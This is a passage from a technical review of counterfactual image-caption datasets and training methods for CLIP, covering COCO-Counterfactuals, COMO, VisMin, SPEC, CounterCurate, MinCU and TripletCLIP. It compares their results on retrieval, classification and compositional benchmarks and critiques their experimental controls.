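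Much of the improvement must therefore have come from ranking the right answer above captions and images other than the partner. A better grasp of individual nouns could have helped, since many captions in the pool describe similar scenes, and so could familiarity with how Stable Diffusion draws those scenes. Le and colleagues do not report the trained models' text, image and group scores on the held-out pairs, which would be more informative because they compare only the partners with each other.

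*Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) found that retrieval models searching a mix of real and generated images tended to rank the generated ones higher, even though they did not match the query better. Adding generated images to the training data strengthened this preference. The proposed explanation is that generated images cause the encoder to put extra information into the image vector, which raises the matching score. A general preference for generated images cannot by itself raise a score on COCO-Counterfactuals, because it would favor right and wrong answers equally. But if image vectors depend on how a picture was made as well as on its content, training on Stable Diffusion images could make CLIP better at interpreting similar images.

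The held-out pairs may also closely resemble the training pairs, because several counterfactual pairs can come from captions of the same photograph. If the split ignored this, most test captions had a similar caption in the training data, such as another description of the same child on the same sofa.

### Ordinary retrieval on Flickr30k and MS-COCO

The Flickr30k test has neither problem, since its 1,000 images are real photographs from a different collection. The MS-COCO test images are also real, but they come from the source dataset. "Mean" is again the average of six recall scores.

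| Training set | Flickr30k text R@1 | Flickr30k image R@1 | Flickr30k mean | MS-COCO text R@1 | MS-COCO image R@1 | MS-COCO mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.10 | 69.40 | 84.13 | 50.12 | 30.73 | 60.49 |
| Real data | 77.90 | 75.14 | 89.06 | 57.33 | 41.13 | 69.23 |
| Half mix | 76.66 | 75.75 | 89.05 | 56.91 | 39.92 | 68.25 |
| 60% mix | 78.28 | 76.13 | 89.53 | 58.06 | 41.63 | 69.58 |
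| 67% mix | 77.75 | 76.38 | 89.41 | 58.02 | 41.82 | 69.62 |

(CLIP's starting point of 67.10% for text retrieval on Flickr30k is well below the 78.4% that Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured. The two teams probably set up the search differently, perhaps with different numbers of captions per photograph. This does not affect comparisons within the table.)

Le and colleagues stress that every model trained with counterfactuals beat the original CLIP on Flickr30k by about 5 points, but the model trained only on real data also gained 4.93 points. Replacing half of the real data with counterfactuals changed the mean by at most 0.01 points. Text retrieval got slightly worse at R@1, and image retrieval got slightly better.

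Replacing half of the real training examples with generated images did not reduce performance on Flickr30k. By contrast, Le and colleagues cite earlier work on image recognition in which models needed five times as many synthetic images as real ones to reach similar accuracy. The half-generated training set contained more distinct images, which may have helped.

On MS-COCO, the half mix, which replaces some of the real data with counterfactuals, scored 0.98 points below real data on average and 1.21 points below it at image R@1. Kaushik and colleagues had seen a similar drop with rewritten text. Le and colleagues write that their counterfactuals, unlike those in some earlier work, improve results on the source dataset, but this is true only of the two larger mixes, which add counterfactuals without removing any real data.

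The larger mixes beat real data on both tests. The 60% mix led by 0.47 points on Flickr30k and 0.35 points on MS-COCO, and its lead was statistically significant on every Flickr30k measure. But the lead was small. For text R@1 on Flickr30k, it was 0.38 points, or about four photographs in 1,000.

It is also unclear whether the counterfactuals caused the improvement. The 60% mix has two and a half times as many examples as the real data, so with batches of 128, one pass through it takes about 272 updates instead of 109. At such a low learning rate, the model trained on real data may have been undertrained, and more updates might have helped it too. Le and colleagues did not train a model on 34,820 real image-caption pairs, or on the real data for an equal number of updates. Their results support only the conclusion that someone who has already used all the available real data can gain a little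 by adding counterfactuals made from its captions. In *RePair*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) retested the approach with a larger set of real photographs, and it performed about as well as plain fine-tuning.

### Classification, and why more pairs did not help

Le and colleagues also tested the same models on zero-shot classification, using six image datasets. CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes, Food101 contains pictures of dishes, and the two Caltech sets and ImageNet cover a wide range of objects. All numbers are percentages of images labelled correctly.

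| Test set | Before training | Real data | Half mix | 60% mix | 67% mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 88.80 | 89.21 | 89.45 | 89.16 | 88.51 |
| CIFAR100 | 64.17 | 63.89 | 66.67 | 66.88 | 65.97 |
| Food101 | 84.17 | 82.67 | 83.13 | 82.12 | 82.06 |
| Caltech101 | 90.32 | 92.77 | 92.63 | 92.87 | 92.77 |
| Caltech256 | 83.43 | 85.05 | 85.21 | 84.95 | 84.59 |
| ImageNet | 59.25 | 59.55 | 59.66 | 59.22 | 58.88 |
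| Mean | 78.36 | 78.85 | 79.46 | 79.20 | 78.80 |

This is the best result for counterfactuals outside the held-out pairs. At equal size, the half mix raised the mean by 1.10 points, compared with 0.49 points for real data. But about three quarters of that lead comes from CIFAR100, where the half mix was 2.78 points ahead. On the other five collections, its average lead was less than 0.2 points.

Adding more counterfactuals then lowered the mean to 79.20 with the 60% mix and to 78.80 with the 67% mix, slightly below the result for real data. Le and colleagues describe this as saturation, a point beyond which more counterfactuals bring no further improvement. They place it at 50% counterfactuals for classification and 60% for Flickr30k.

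Those percentages are not a reliable guide to choosing a mix, because the amount of data and training changed too. Between the half mix and the 60% mix, the real data doubled, the counterfactual data tripled, and the number of updates per pass grew by a factor of 2.5. Only the step from the 60% mix to the 67% mix isolates the effect of adding counterfactuals, because it added about 7,000 counterfactual image-caption pairs and left the amount of real data almost the same. After that step, accuracy fell on all six classification sets, the Flickr30k mean fell by 0.12 points, and the MS-COCO mean rose by 0.04.

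One reason may be that the edits are narrow, a weakness Joshi and He had identified in edited text. The Intel program changes only nouns and often repeats the same swap, so later pairs would add little to what CLIP had already learned from earlier ones.

Repetition can explain why the gains stop, but not why accuracy then falls below its starting point on CIFAR10, Food101 and ImageNet. Forgetting is a likelier cause of the fall. CLIP learned its classes from 400 million varied examples, and each further update on everyday scenes can make it less accurate on other kinds of images. The Food101 results fit this explanation, since every training set lowered accuracy there, including the one with only real photographs. Errors in the generated images could also contribute. Separating these causes would require continuing training on real photographs for the same number of updates and checking whether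 accuracy drops as far.

### Do the gains follow the altered words?

Le and colleagues suggest a more specific reason for the uneven results, which is that CLIP may improve on the classes whose names appear among the altered words. For each collection, they counted the counterfactual pairs in which at least one of the two altered words matched a class label, and compared this count with how much training changed accuracy.

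| Test set | Matching counterfactual pairs | Average change over the three mixes | Half mix's lead over real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 3,446 | +2.31 | +2.78 |
| ImageNet | 887 | 0.00 | +0.11 |
| Caltech256 | 744 | +1.49 | +0.16 |
| CIFAR10 | 398 | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| Caltech101 | 354 | +2.44 | −0.14 |
| Food101 | 28 | −1.73 | +0.46 |

CIFAR100 has by far the most matches and the second-largest average gain. Food101 has the fewest matches and is the only collection where accuracy fell with every mix. Across all 18 accuracy changes (six collections with three mixes each), the Pearson correlation between the change and the number of matches is 0.522, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur about 2.6% of the time (p = 0.026).

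That calculation treats the 18 changes as independent, but they come from only six collections. The three changes for each collection share one count of matches, and they are similar because they come from the same images and classes. Averaging each collection's three changes, as in the table, leaves six points. The correlation is then about 0.54, almost the same as before, but the p-value rises to about 0.27, which is no evidence of a relationship.

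A second difficulty is that the changes are measured from the original CLIP, so they include the effects of ordinary fine-tuning. Performance on Caltech101 improved by 2.31 points with the half mix but by 2.45 with real data alone, so the counterfactuals did not contribute to the gain. Performance on Food101 fell by 1.04 points with the half mix and by 1.50 with real data alone, so a shortage of altered food words cannot have caused the loss.

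The half mix's advantage over the model trained on real data has a correlation of 0.94 with the number of matches, but this depends entirely on CIFAR100. Among the other five collections, the correlation is −0.42, and Food101, with 28 matches, has the largest advantage of the five.

For CIFAR100, the explanation remains plausible. Its classes include baby, boy, girl, man and woman, and the Intel program altered words for people in thousands of captions. But these are only five of the 100 classes. A 20-point rise in accuracy on them would raise the overall score by only one point, so either these five improved enormously or other classes improved too. Accuracy for each class would settle the matter, but Le and colleagues give only totals. They suggest that future work choose the edits to suit the task, which would test the explanation directly. If it is right, counterfactuals about dishes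 should raise the score on Food101.

### Training without the wrongly matched images

Annotators failed to match 26.82% of the generated images to their captions. To see how much harm these images did, Le and colleagues removed them and repeated the training with all the real data and 20,385 approved counterfactual image-caption pairs. The 60% mix had nearly the same number of counterfactual pairs, so the two runs differ mainly in the quality of those pairs.

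The Flickr30k mean was 89.36 with the approved images and 89.53 with the unfiltered ones. Individual scores differed more. Text R@1 fell from 78.28 with the approved images to 75.91 with the unfiltered ones, while image R@1 rose from 76.13 to 77.66. Le and colleagues conclude that training works despite the errors and that nobody needs to check the images by hand.

The paper's conclusion that training tolerates bad edits may hold only for random batches, which rarely contain both the original and its counterfactual. Suppose that an edit fails and the caption "A small child lounges with a toy in his hand" comes with another picture of a remote. In a random batch, CLIP compares that picture with captions about buses, kitchens and tennis players. The toy caption is still by far the best match, so the mistake barely affects the loss. If the original image and caption were in the batch too, CLIP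 would have to score the toy caption above the remote caption for a picture of a remote, and the loss would push the model strongly in the wrong direction.

The filter also applied to individual images, so when annotators approved only one image in a counterfactual pair, that image was kept and the other was removed. If the method depended on complete pairs, this would probably have worsened the results, unless the cleaner data made up for it. The mean barely changed, which fits the other signs that pairing contributed little to the results.

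### COMO: the same idea with partners in one batch

A separate paper, *Improving Vision and Language Concepts Understanding with Multimodal Counterfactual Samples* (Lai, Song and colleagues, European Conference on Computer Vision, 2024), makes the comparison that is missing here. It presents a training method called COMO. Despite the similar name, its dataset, COCO-CF, is different from COCO-Counterfactuals and much larger, with 567,000 counterfactual images made from the captions of 113,000 MS-COCO photographs.

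The process also differs in changing adjectives, verbs and adverbs as well as nouns, so "a white and red bus" can become "a blue and red bus". Stable Diffusion then generates ten images from the altered caption alone, without sharing attention maps with an original. The program keeps the image with the highest combined similarity to the altered caption and the original photograph. Each pair therefore contains a real photograph and a generated image, which can differ in much more than the edited detail.

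COMO puts both partners in the same batch and gives close alternatives extra weight. Write $S_{ij}=\exp(t_i\cdot v_j/\tau)$ for caption $i$ and image $j$, and $n$ for the number of image-caption pairs in the batch. The term for caption $i$ is

$$-\log\frac{S_{ii}}{S_{ii}+\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}S_{ij}}\qquad\text{with}\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{(n-1)\,S_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq i}S_{ik}}$$

and a matching term covers the choice of a caption for each image. The weights of the wrong answers average 1, but an answer that scores far above the other wrong ones takes nearly all the weight. Lai and colleagues used batches of 16, so a single close alternative can have a weight of almost 15. In the earlier invented example of the remote and the toy, this would raise the loss from 0.127 to about 1.11.

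COCO-Counterfactuals uses Winoground and VL-Checklist to test the effect of batching. In VL-Checklist, a model must choose between a correct caption for a photograph and a version with one word changed. The numbers are averages over the three parts of each test.

| Training of CLIP | VL-Checklist | Winoground |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.67 | 16.75 |
| Real data | 70.84 | 16.50 |
| Real data and counterfactuals, random batches | 70.95 | 16.75 |
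| Real data and counterfactuals, partners in one batch | 76.93 | 17.58 |

Lai and colleagues found that more than half a million counterfactuals made almost no difference with random batches, but raised the VL-Checklist average by 6 points when partners were in the same batch. The extra weighting contributed less than one of those points, since the average reached 76.08 without it. The contrast is especially sharp because their batches were much smaller than those of Le and colleagues, and random batches of 16 almost never contain both partners. Still, it suggests that COCO-Counterfactuals could have had more effect on close distinctions if partners had been in the same batch.

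It is less certain how much CLIP learned about meaning, because its scores on Winoground barely improved. The text score rose from 30.50% to 31.00%, the image score from 11.00% to 12.00% and the group score from 8.75% to 9.75%. These are gains of two, four and four items out of 400, and the group score is still well below chance.

A shortcut could produce this gap between the two tests. Each COCO-CF pair contains a real photograph with a natural caption and a generated image with an altered caption, so a model can tell them apart by traces of generation and editing alone. This would help on VL-Checklist, which pairs photographs with one original and one altered caption, but not on Winoground, which offers no such clue. One result suggests that the shortcut isn't the whole explanation. When Lai and colleagues trained with only the counterfactual images, the VL-Checklist average still rose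 to 74.80, nearly as high as the 75.07 it reached with only the altered captions.

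## VisMin: editing photographs by object, attribute, count and position

VisMin, like COMO, places each altered pair in the same batch as its original. It edits real photographs where possible, changing the object, an attribute such as colour, the number of objects, or their positions. Awal and colleagues' results differ widely by kind of change. After training, CLIP's group score rose by 54 points on changes of number but stayed near zero on changes of position.

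### Repainting photographs and rearranging scenes

For objects and attributes, the process starts with human captions, mostly from MS-COCO. Mixtral, a language model, takes a caption such as "A dog in the middle of the couch" and generates five proposed edits, such as "change dog to doll", each with a new caption. Its instructions forbid synonyms and subcategories, which should exclude swaps like "kids" to "girls", a source of errors in COCO-Counterfactuals. Mixtral then reviews the proposals and rejects 40% of them.

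Next, a detector called Grounding DINO finds the dog in the photograph and masks it. An inpainting model, an image generator that fills a gap in a picture to match its surroundings, is given the photograph, the mask and the phrase "a doll". It repaints the masked region and leaves the rest of the photograph largely unchanged. However, the replacement has to fit where the original object was.

Generators of this kind are poor at moving objects or changing how many there are, so Awal and colleagues built synthetic scenes for those edits. Mixtral writes a caption and a layout that gives each object a rectangle on the canvas. In one scene, a cup of coffee stands to the right of some cookies. A layout-based generator then draws the scene. To change the positions, a program swaps the rectangles and cuts the objects out of the first picture, and GLIGEN, another layout-based generator, blends them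 in at their new places. To change the count, an erasing tool removes one or more objects, so the edited picture always contains fewer objects than the original.

### The question-answering filter and the human checks

Le and colleagues used CLIP to choose their images, but CLIP cannot verify a distinction that its vectors barely reflect. VisMin instead filters images with questions, which Mixtral generates from the caption and the edit instruction. LLaVA, a visual question-answering model, then answers them using the image. For the doll, suitable questions would be whether there is a doll on the couch and whether there is still a dog. Some questions concern only the edited region and others the background. The filter discards an image if the answers do not match the expected ones, and it removed 75% of the synthesized images.

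The training data received no further checks. Crowd workers carried out four checks on the test set, and at least four of five workers had to agree each time. This table gives the share that passed, with the first check in the top three rows.

| Question | Object | Attribute | Count | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the image look natural? | 64% | 80% | 41% | 22% |
| Does the caption make sense? | 84% | 79% | 75% | 70% |
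| Does the image match the caption? | 83% | 89% | 52% | 65% |
| Does the image show the edit and no other change? | 81% | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Does the instruction change only one aspect? | 81% | 86% | 85% | 84% |
| Does the new caption follow the instruction? | 95% | 94% | 94% | 95% |

26% of the synthetic images passed the first check. If the pass rate for each later check counts only the images that passed the one before, about 17% passed all four.

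The table also gives a rough idea of the noise in the training data. If the training images resemble those the workers saw, about half of the counting images and a third of the position images would fail the caption-matching test, though requiring four out of five workers to agree is a strict standard.

The training set has 64,392 samples, each pairing an original with its edited version. Of these, 37,017 are for objects, 10,352 for attributes, 10,050 for counts and 6,973 for positions. The test set has 2,084 samples, with 579 for objects, 294 for attributes, 589 for counts and 622 for positions. The training and test photographs come from separate parts of MS-COCO.

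### SPEC and CounterCurate

Two other projects built edited pairs for number and position. One is SPEC, a dataset that Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Synthesize, Diagnose, and Optimize*. They generated pictures of single objects, cut the objects out, arranged them on a blank canvas, and used an inpainting model to fill in the background. To keep the background consistent, they filled in the area around one object first and extended that scene for every version. SPEC covers size, position, existence and count, with up to nine versions of a scene. The captions follow templates, such as "a photo of three snowboards".

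*CounterCurate* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) started from Flickr30k photographs in which people had marked the objects. It swapped left and right by mirroring the photograph and changing the word in the caption. To swap above and below, it used GLIGEN to draw a new picture with the two objects' places exchanged. To change counts, it used GLIGEN to paint over an object, often with a plant. For objects and attributes, GPT-4V wrote altered captions and the image generator DALL-E 3 made new pictures from them, so those pairs are not image edits in the strict sense.

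Zhang and colleagues also measured how much each part of an edited pair contributes. They trained a small CLIP model on their position data and tested whether it could pick the correct one of two opposite captions for each image, a task on which guessing scores 50%.

| Training data | Left or right | Above or below |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.55% | 52.80% |
| Altered captions only | 55.86% | 62.25% |
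| Altered images only | 54.35% | 56.79% |
| Both, random batches | 69.99% | 91.24% |
| Both, partners in one batch | 75.88% | 91.52% |

Altered captions and altered images did far more together than either alone. Putting partners in the same batch added about six points for left and right and almost nothing for above and below, but in Lai and colleagues' experiment with COMO, nearly the whole gain depended on partners sharing a batch. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 1,024, so partners would have been in the same batch by chance more often. They also trained for 50 passes with random batches, compared with 15 when partners shared a batch.

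The high score on above and below may partly reflect a shortcut. Real photographs show the usual arrangement, while generated images show the reversed one, such as a street above a young child, so a model could match odd captions to generated images. Zhang and colleagues reply that "above" and "below" occur equally often and that both words appear with both kinds of image. That rules out a shortcut based on the word alone, but not one based on how plausible the whole caption is. The score was 16 points lower on mirrored photographs, which lack this clue.

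### Results by type of change

Awal and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP model than the one Le and colleagues used. They kept CLIP's ordinary loss and changed only the batches, putting each edited pair in the same batch as its original. In every pass, the model therefore compared the dog photograph with the doll caption and the doll picture with the dog caption. Training ran for five passes with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate 20 times that of Le and colleagues.

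For comparison, they trained the same model on NegCLIP's altered captions and on the CounterCurate and SPEC data. These are the group scores on VisMin's test set, where chance is 16.67%:

| Training data | Object | Attribute | Count | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.07% | 57.82% | 18.17% | 1.45% |
| NegCLIP | 80.66% | 71.77% | 42.28% | 1.13% |
| CounterCurate | 84.46% | 72.79% | 31.92% | 7.40% |
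| SPEC | 78.58% | 63.95% | 32.43% | 1.13% |
| VisMin | 86.36% | 75.85% | 72.33% | 1.29% |
| Crowd workers | 83.07% | 76.87% | 86.41% | 76.20% |

Training CLIP on VisMin's data raised its average score across the four types of edit by 20 points, and two thirds of that gain came from counting. On objects, the trained model scored higher than the crowd workers, but the original CLIP was already close to them.

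The model trained on VisMin has an advantage here because VisMin's training and test pairs come from the same process. Such an advantage can be large. On SPEC's caption-choice test, the model trained on SPEC scored 87% and the one trained on VisMin scored 44%. Awal and colleagues also did not run a control in which they fine-tuned CLIP on the same captions and pictures without the edits. In Le and colleagues' experiments, such a control produced about half of the gain on held-out pairs.

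NegCLIP raised the attribute score by 14 points and the count score by 24 without any edited images, while VisMin raised them by 18 and 54. Most of the attribute gain may therefore not need edited images, but they seem to help counting a good deal.

Some of the counting gain could come from how the pairs were made. The lower number always goes with the picture from which a tool has erased something, so a model could learn to link signs of erasure with smaller numbers. But the VisMin model also improved from 33.65% to 49.84% on CountBench, a separate counting test that does not use VisMin's erased pictures. This is good evidence that it learned something about number as well.

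### Why position did not improve

In the position test, CLIP got 9 of the 622 items entirely right before training and 8 afterwards. Scores this far below chance might suggest that CLIP systematically prefers the wrong answer, but there is a simpler explanation. Let $D$ be the total score of the two correct pairings minus that of the two incorrect ones, as in the numerator of directional similarity, and define

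$$P=s(C_0,I_0)+s(C_0,I_1)-s(C_1,I_0)-s(C_1,I_1)$$

$P$ is CLIP's general preference for one caption over the other, regardless of the image. Both caption choices are right exactly when $D>|P|$. Both image choices are right exactly when $D$ exceeds the size of CLIP's general preference for one image over the other. If CLIP's vectors barely encode which object is on the left, $D$ is close to zero, and even a slight preference for one caption or image makes CLIP fail the item. A group score near zero is therefore consistent with a model that barely encodes the distinction.

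A shortage of training data does not convincingly explain the difference between the counting and position results. Counting had only about 1.4 times as many samples as position, yet its score rose by 54 points. Poor image quality does not explain the difference either, because position images matched their captions more often than counting images did, although they looked less natural.

Awal and colleagues also trained Idefics2, which feeds image features into a language model and answers in text, on the same edited pairs. They turned the pairs into questions with two options, and the model's group score on position rose from 4.8% to 69.3%, so the pairs do contain a usable signal. Part of that gain may be specific to VisMin's scenes and question format, because Idefics2 improved only from 68.04% to 74.42% on What's Up, a test with real photographs of objects in different positions.

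Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, tested whether training can teach CLIP left from right. They trained 24 small CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 annotated images and varied the share of captions that stated a spatial relation, up to 100%. The models then had to choose which of two photographs, showing the same objects in opposite positions, matched a caption. Average accuracy was 50.0%, which is chance, and the share of spatial captions made no difference. Adding each image's left-right counterpart to its batch gave accuracies of 47% to 53%. Three attempts to fine-tune a pretrained CLIP, one of them with swapped pairs in the batch, ended between 48.5% and 51.5%.

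The text encoder was part of the problem. Even when every training caption stated a relation, the vectors for "left" and "right" had a cosine similarity of 0.987. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou point out that the two words occur in nearly identical contexts, so an ordinary contrastive loss does not force the encoder to separate them.

SPEC's apparent success with position may come only from learning to tell whether two objects are side by side or one above the other. After training with Peng and colleagues' method, CLIP chose correctly among left, right, above and below about 47% of the time, up from about 27%. A model that could identify the axis but guessed which object was at which end would score 50%. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found that, in controlled pictures, CLIP's image vectors identify the axis almost perfectly but, for nine of ten models, contain almost no information about which object is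 at which end. VisMin swaps two objects along the same axis, so knowing the axis does not help. This would explain why SPEC's data did not improve CLIP's position score on VisMin.

CounterCurate's 7.40% is harder to interpret. It amounts to 46 correct items, compared with 8 for VisMin's own position data, but it is still less than half the score expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues' result on mirrored photographs also shows that CLIP can learn some left-right distinctions. However, their test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, while Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested on pictures from another source, so the learning may not carry over well to new sources. The two teams also used different models, data and training lengths, so their results do not strictly conflict.

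### Transfer to other tests

Awal and colleagues tested the same models on other datasets. EqBen contains pairs with small differences, taken from neighbouring video frames, graphics software and image generators. MMVP pairs photographs that CLIP's image encoder gives similar embeddings, although people can see clear differences. The Winoground and EqBen results are group scores.

| Test | No training | NegCLIP | CounterCurate | SPEC | VisMin |
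|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 8.50% | 7.00% | 9.00% | 4.75% | 9.75% |
| EqBen | 21.43% | 30.00% | 28.57% | 30.71% | 33.57% |
| MMVP | 19.26% | 29.63% | 25.19% | 30.37% | 32.59% |
| What's Up | 37.70% | 41.20% | 44.29% | 43.35% | 43.99% |
| SugarCrepe | 73.00% | 85.73% | 83.66% | 79.34% | 81.44% |

VisMin's data gave the best result on the first three tests, which require choosing between images as well as captions. The gain on Winoground is only five items out of 400. The EqBen scores are all multiples of 1/140, which suggests a sample of 140 items. If so, VisMin raised the number of correct items from 30 to 47, while NegCLIP, which uses edited captions but no edited images, reached 42. That five-item difference is too small to be sure that edited images work better than edited captions.

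On SugarCrepe, which has one image per item, NegCLIP scored four points higher than VisMin. Awal and colleagues suggest that NegCLIP's training captions resemble those in the test. Training on VisMin raised CLIP's score on What's Up by six points, but that test covers "on" and "under" as well as left and right, so the increase does not show that CLIP learned left from right.

On EqBen's video pairs, VisMin training raised the group score from 40% to 65% for cooking videos, where objects often change between frames. On two sets dominated by actions, the score rose from 0% to 5% on one and stayed at 10% on the other. VisMin's training data has no changes of action. All these scores are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 items per set.

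VisMin's data helped the larger model more. With ViT-B/32, the version that Le and colleagues used, it raised the average by 2.37 points on tests with one image per item and by 3.24 on tests with several. With ViT-L/14, the gains were 6.88 and 9.21. Awal and colleagues attribute the larger gains to the model's greater capacity.

### Ordinary retrieval and classification

Training CLIP on VisMin also improved its ordinary retrieval on MS-COCO, which Awal and colleagues take as a sign that it now matches images and text better in general. They give the R@5 scores only in a chart. Familiarity with MS-COCO could explain the improvement, since most of VisMin's data starts from MS-COCO captions and photographs, and Le and colleagues saw a large gain from unedited MS-COCO data alone. Zhang and colleagues trained on CounterCurate's attribute data, which comes from Flickr30k, and saw no overall gain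 on MS-COCO, where the average R@1 fell from 47.96% to 47.39%.

VisMin training lowered classification accuracy on ImageNet from 75.53% to 68.20%, and NegCLIP training lowered it to 65.50%. VisMin's loss of about seven points is hard to reconcile with a general improvement in matching images and text, and it is much larger than any loss Le and colleagues saw on ImageNet at their lower learning rate.

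Peng and colleagues found a way to limit such losses. Alongside the edited images, they trained CLIP on ordinary image-caption pairs from the web, with a separate loss for each kind of data. They measured the average accuracy on SPEC and on nine standard classification and retrieval tests:

| Training of CLIP | SPEC, choosing captions | SPEC, choosing images | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 30.5% | 67.5% |
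| Edited data only | 64.3% | 60.8% | 62.4% |
| Web data only | 32.2% | 31.5% | 69.4% |
| Both | 53.3% | 49.4% | 68.7% |

The web data prevented the loss on standard tests but reduced the gain on SPEC by about 11 points. Peng and colleagues also ran the control that VisMin lacks, fine-tuning without hard negatives. On EqBen, the group score was 10.1% for the original CLIP, 11.1% after plain fine-tuning and 11.7% after their full method, so most of that small gain did not need edited pairs. The edits made a clearer difference on ARO's relation test, where the same three models scored 63.9%, 68.0% and 73.7%.

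### General multimodal models and newer editors

Awal and colleagues also tested the general multimodal models of 2024, which take pictures and text and reply in words. GPT-4o had group scores of 93.44% on objects, 87.07% on attributes, 68.42% on counts and 46.78% on positions. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 78.76%, 72.45%, 37.52% and 9.81%. Position was the weakest type for both, although these models did better on it than CLIP. (Such a model answers the four questions in an item separately, so guessing would give it a group score of 6.25%, not 16.67%.)

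Image editors have improved since VisMin. *MinCU* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test with the same four types of change. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the editing instructions, and Nano Banana 2, an editor that follows written instructions, applied them to real photographs, even when they called for moving an object or changing the count. An automatic check rejected about 12.5% of some 13,800 edited images. Two annotators then rated the rest, and requiring both to give the top rating removed only about 15% more. VisMin's automatic filter alone had removed 75%. The criteria differ, but the much higher yield leaves much less reason to build count and position pairs from synthetic layouts.

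In MinCU, a model sees both pictures, describes the change, names the object and draws boxes around the changed regions. The main score requires all of these to be right. MinCU's scores cannot be compared with VisMin's because the model does not match captions to images.

| Model | Object | Attribute | Count | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 19.67 | 18.13 | 22.17 | 18.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.25 | 46.48 | 26.28 | 42.31 |
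| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 67.64 | 58.95 | 21.96 | 48.21 |
| Small Qwen3-VL, trained on MinCU | 92.30 | 90.56 | 66.87 | 81.74 |

GPT 5.4's descriptions of the changes were about as close to the reference text as those of the other general models, but its boxes overlapped poorly with the correct ones. These low scores therefore do not mean that models of early 2026 fail to detect the changes. Counting is now the hardest type for the other three models in the table, perhaps because it requires finding exactly which of several similar objects appeared or vanished.

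The small trained model's score on held-out edits overstated how well its training carried over to natural photographs. Mu and colleagues trained it on 8,000 edited pairs in which the edited picture always came second. Its overall score was 82.88 on the standard test and 73.88 when they swapped the order in half the pairs. On 501 pairs of natural photographs, it scored 32.54, up from 18.43 before training. Nearly all of that improvement came from changes of position, where the score rose from 19.11 to 47.90. Its scores on objects and attributes fell slightly.

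## TripletCLIP and SPARCL: generating new images in place of edits

Editing a photograph limits what a counterfactual pair can show. In VisMin, the doll had to fit where the dog had been, and no training pair changed an action. A text-to-image generator can instead create a new scene from the altered caption alone, and fast generators make it practical to produce millions of such images. But the new image will usually differ from the original in background and viewpoint as well as in the object.

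Whether the extra differences do harm depends on whether they are random. Take many pairs that change a dog to a doll, and write the difference between the two image vectors in pair $k$ as

$$v'_k-v_k=a+b+e_k$$

where $a$ is the effect of replacing the dog, $e_k$ stands for accidental differences, and $b$ for any other difference that all the pairs share. Over many pairs the accidental differences tend to cancel, so a large dataset can partly make up for them. The shared difference doesn't cancel. If the first image is always a photograph and the second always comes from a generator, $b$ includes the usual traces of generation, and a model can lower its loss by learning those traces instead of learning about dolls.

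### How TripletCLIP makes and uses its pairs

For *TripletCLIP*, Patel, Kusumba and colleagues (2024) generated new images on a much larger scale than the editing projects. They started with CC3M and CC12M, two collections of captioned images from the web, and used captions that a language model had already cleaned up. They then instructed a second language model, Mistral-7B, to write one altered version of each caption that was mostly similar but could not describe the same image. SDXL-turbo, a fast image generator, produced an image from each altered caption without using the original photograph. Generating the captions took three days on eight graphics processors, and generating the images took two days on 30.

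Patel and colleagues report that their dataset, TripletData, contains 13 million image-caption pairs. They used 2.6 million of these pairs in training with CC3M and 8.6 million with CC12M.

Many of these pairs are not strictly counterfactual, because their captions differ in several ways at once. In one example, "white crocus flowers in the forest" became "red orchid flowers in the meadow". The images also differ a great deal, and DINOv2, a model that compares images without using text, easily separated the originals from their generated counterparts.

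The loss extends NegCLIP's. Write $v_i$ and $t_i$ for the vectors of a photograph and its caption, and $v'_i$ and $t'_i$ for those of the generated image and the altered caption. For a batch of $N$ photographs, NegCLIP's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Neg}}(v,t,t')=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}\left(e^{v_i\cdot t_j/\tau}+e^{v_i\cdot t'_j/\tau}\right)}+\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{v_j\cdot t_i/\tau}}\right]$$

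and TripletCLIP adds the same loss with the roles exchanged:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{Neg}}(v,t,t')+\mathcal{L}_{\text{Neg}}(v',t',t)$$

The model must match each photograph and each generated image to its caption among all $2N$ original and altered captions. Each original image-caption pair is therefore always in the same batch as its altered counterpart. Unlike in NegCLIP, every altered caption has its own image.

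The image-choosing half of the loss is weaker than it could be. It compares each original caption only with photographs and each altered caption only with generated images, so the model never has to choose between a photograph and its generated counterpart. This removes one opportunity to exploit traces of generation, but it also gives up a direct comparison that counterfactual pairs make possible. The model can still get better at choosing images indirectly, because the caption-choosing half also widens the gap between correct and incorrect pairings.

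### Gains in training from scratch

Patel and colleagues trained the small ViT-B/32 from scratch and showed every model the same number of image-caption pairs. LaCLIP, their baseline, used only the photographs and the cleaned-up captions. NegCLIP added rule-made false captions, and NegCLIP++ added Mistral's captions without their images. These are the results for CC12M, with Flickr30k scores averaged over text and image retrieval:

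| Model | SugarCrepe | Flickr30k R@5 | ImageNet | Winoground group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaCLIP | 63.54% | 39.50% | 19.72% | 6.25% |
| NegCLIP | 68.00% | 44.15% | 20.22% | 4.25% |
| NegCLIP++ | 72.94% | 43.38% | 19.06% | 5.50% |
| TripletCLIP | 74.45% | 54.14% | 23.31% | 4.25% |

TripletCLIP scored almost 11 points higher than LaCLIP on SugarCrepe, and the new captions alone account for 9.4 of those points. The generated images helped more on other benchmarks, adding almost 11 points on Flickr30k retrieval and about four on ImageNet, where the new captions alone had little or no effect.

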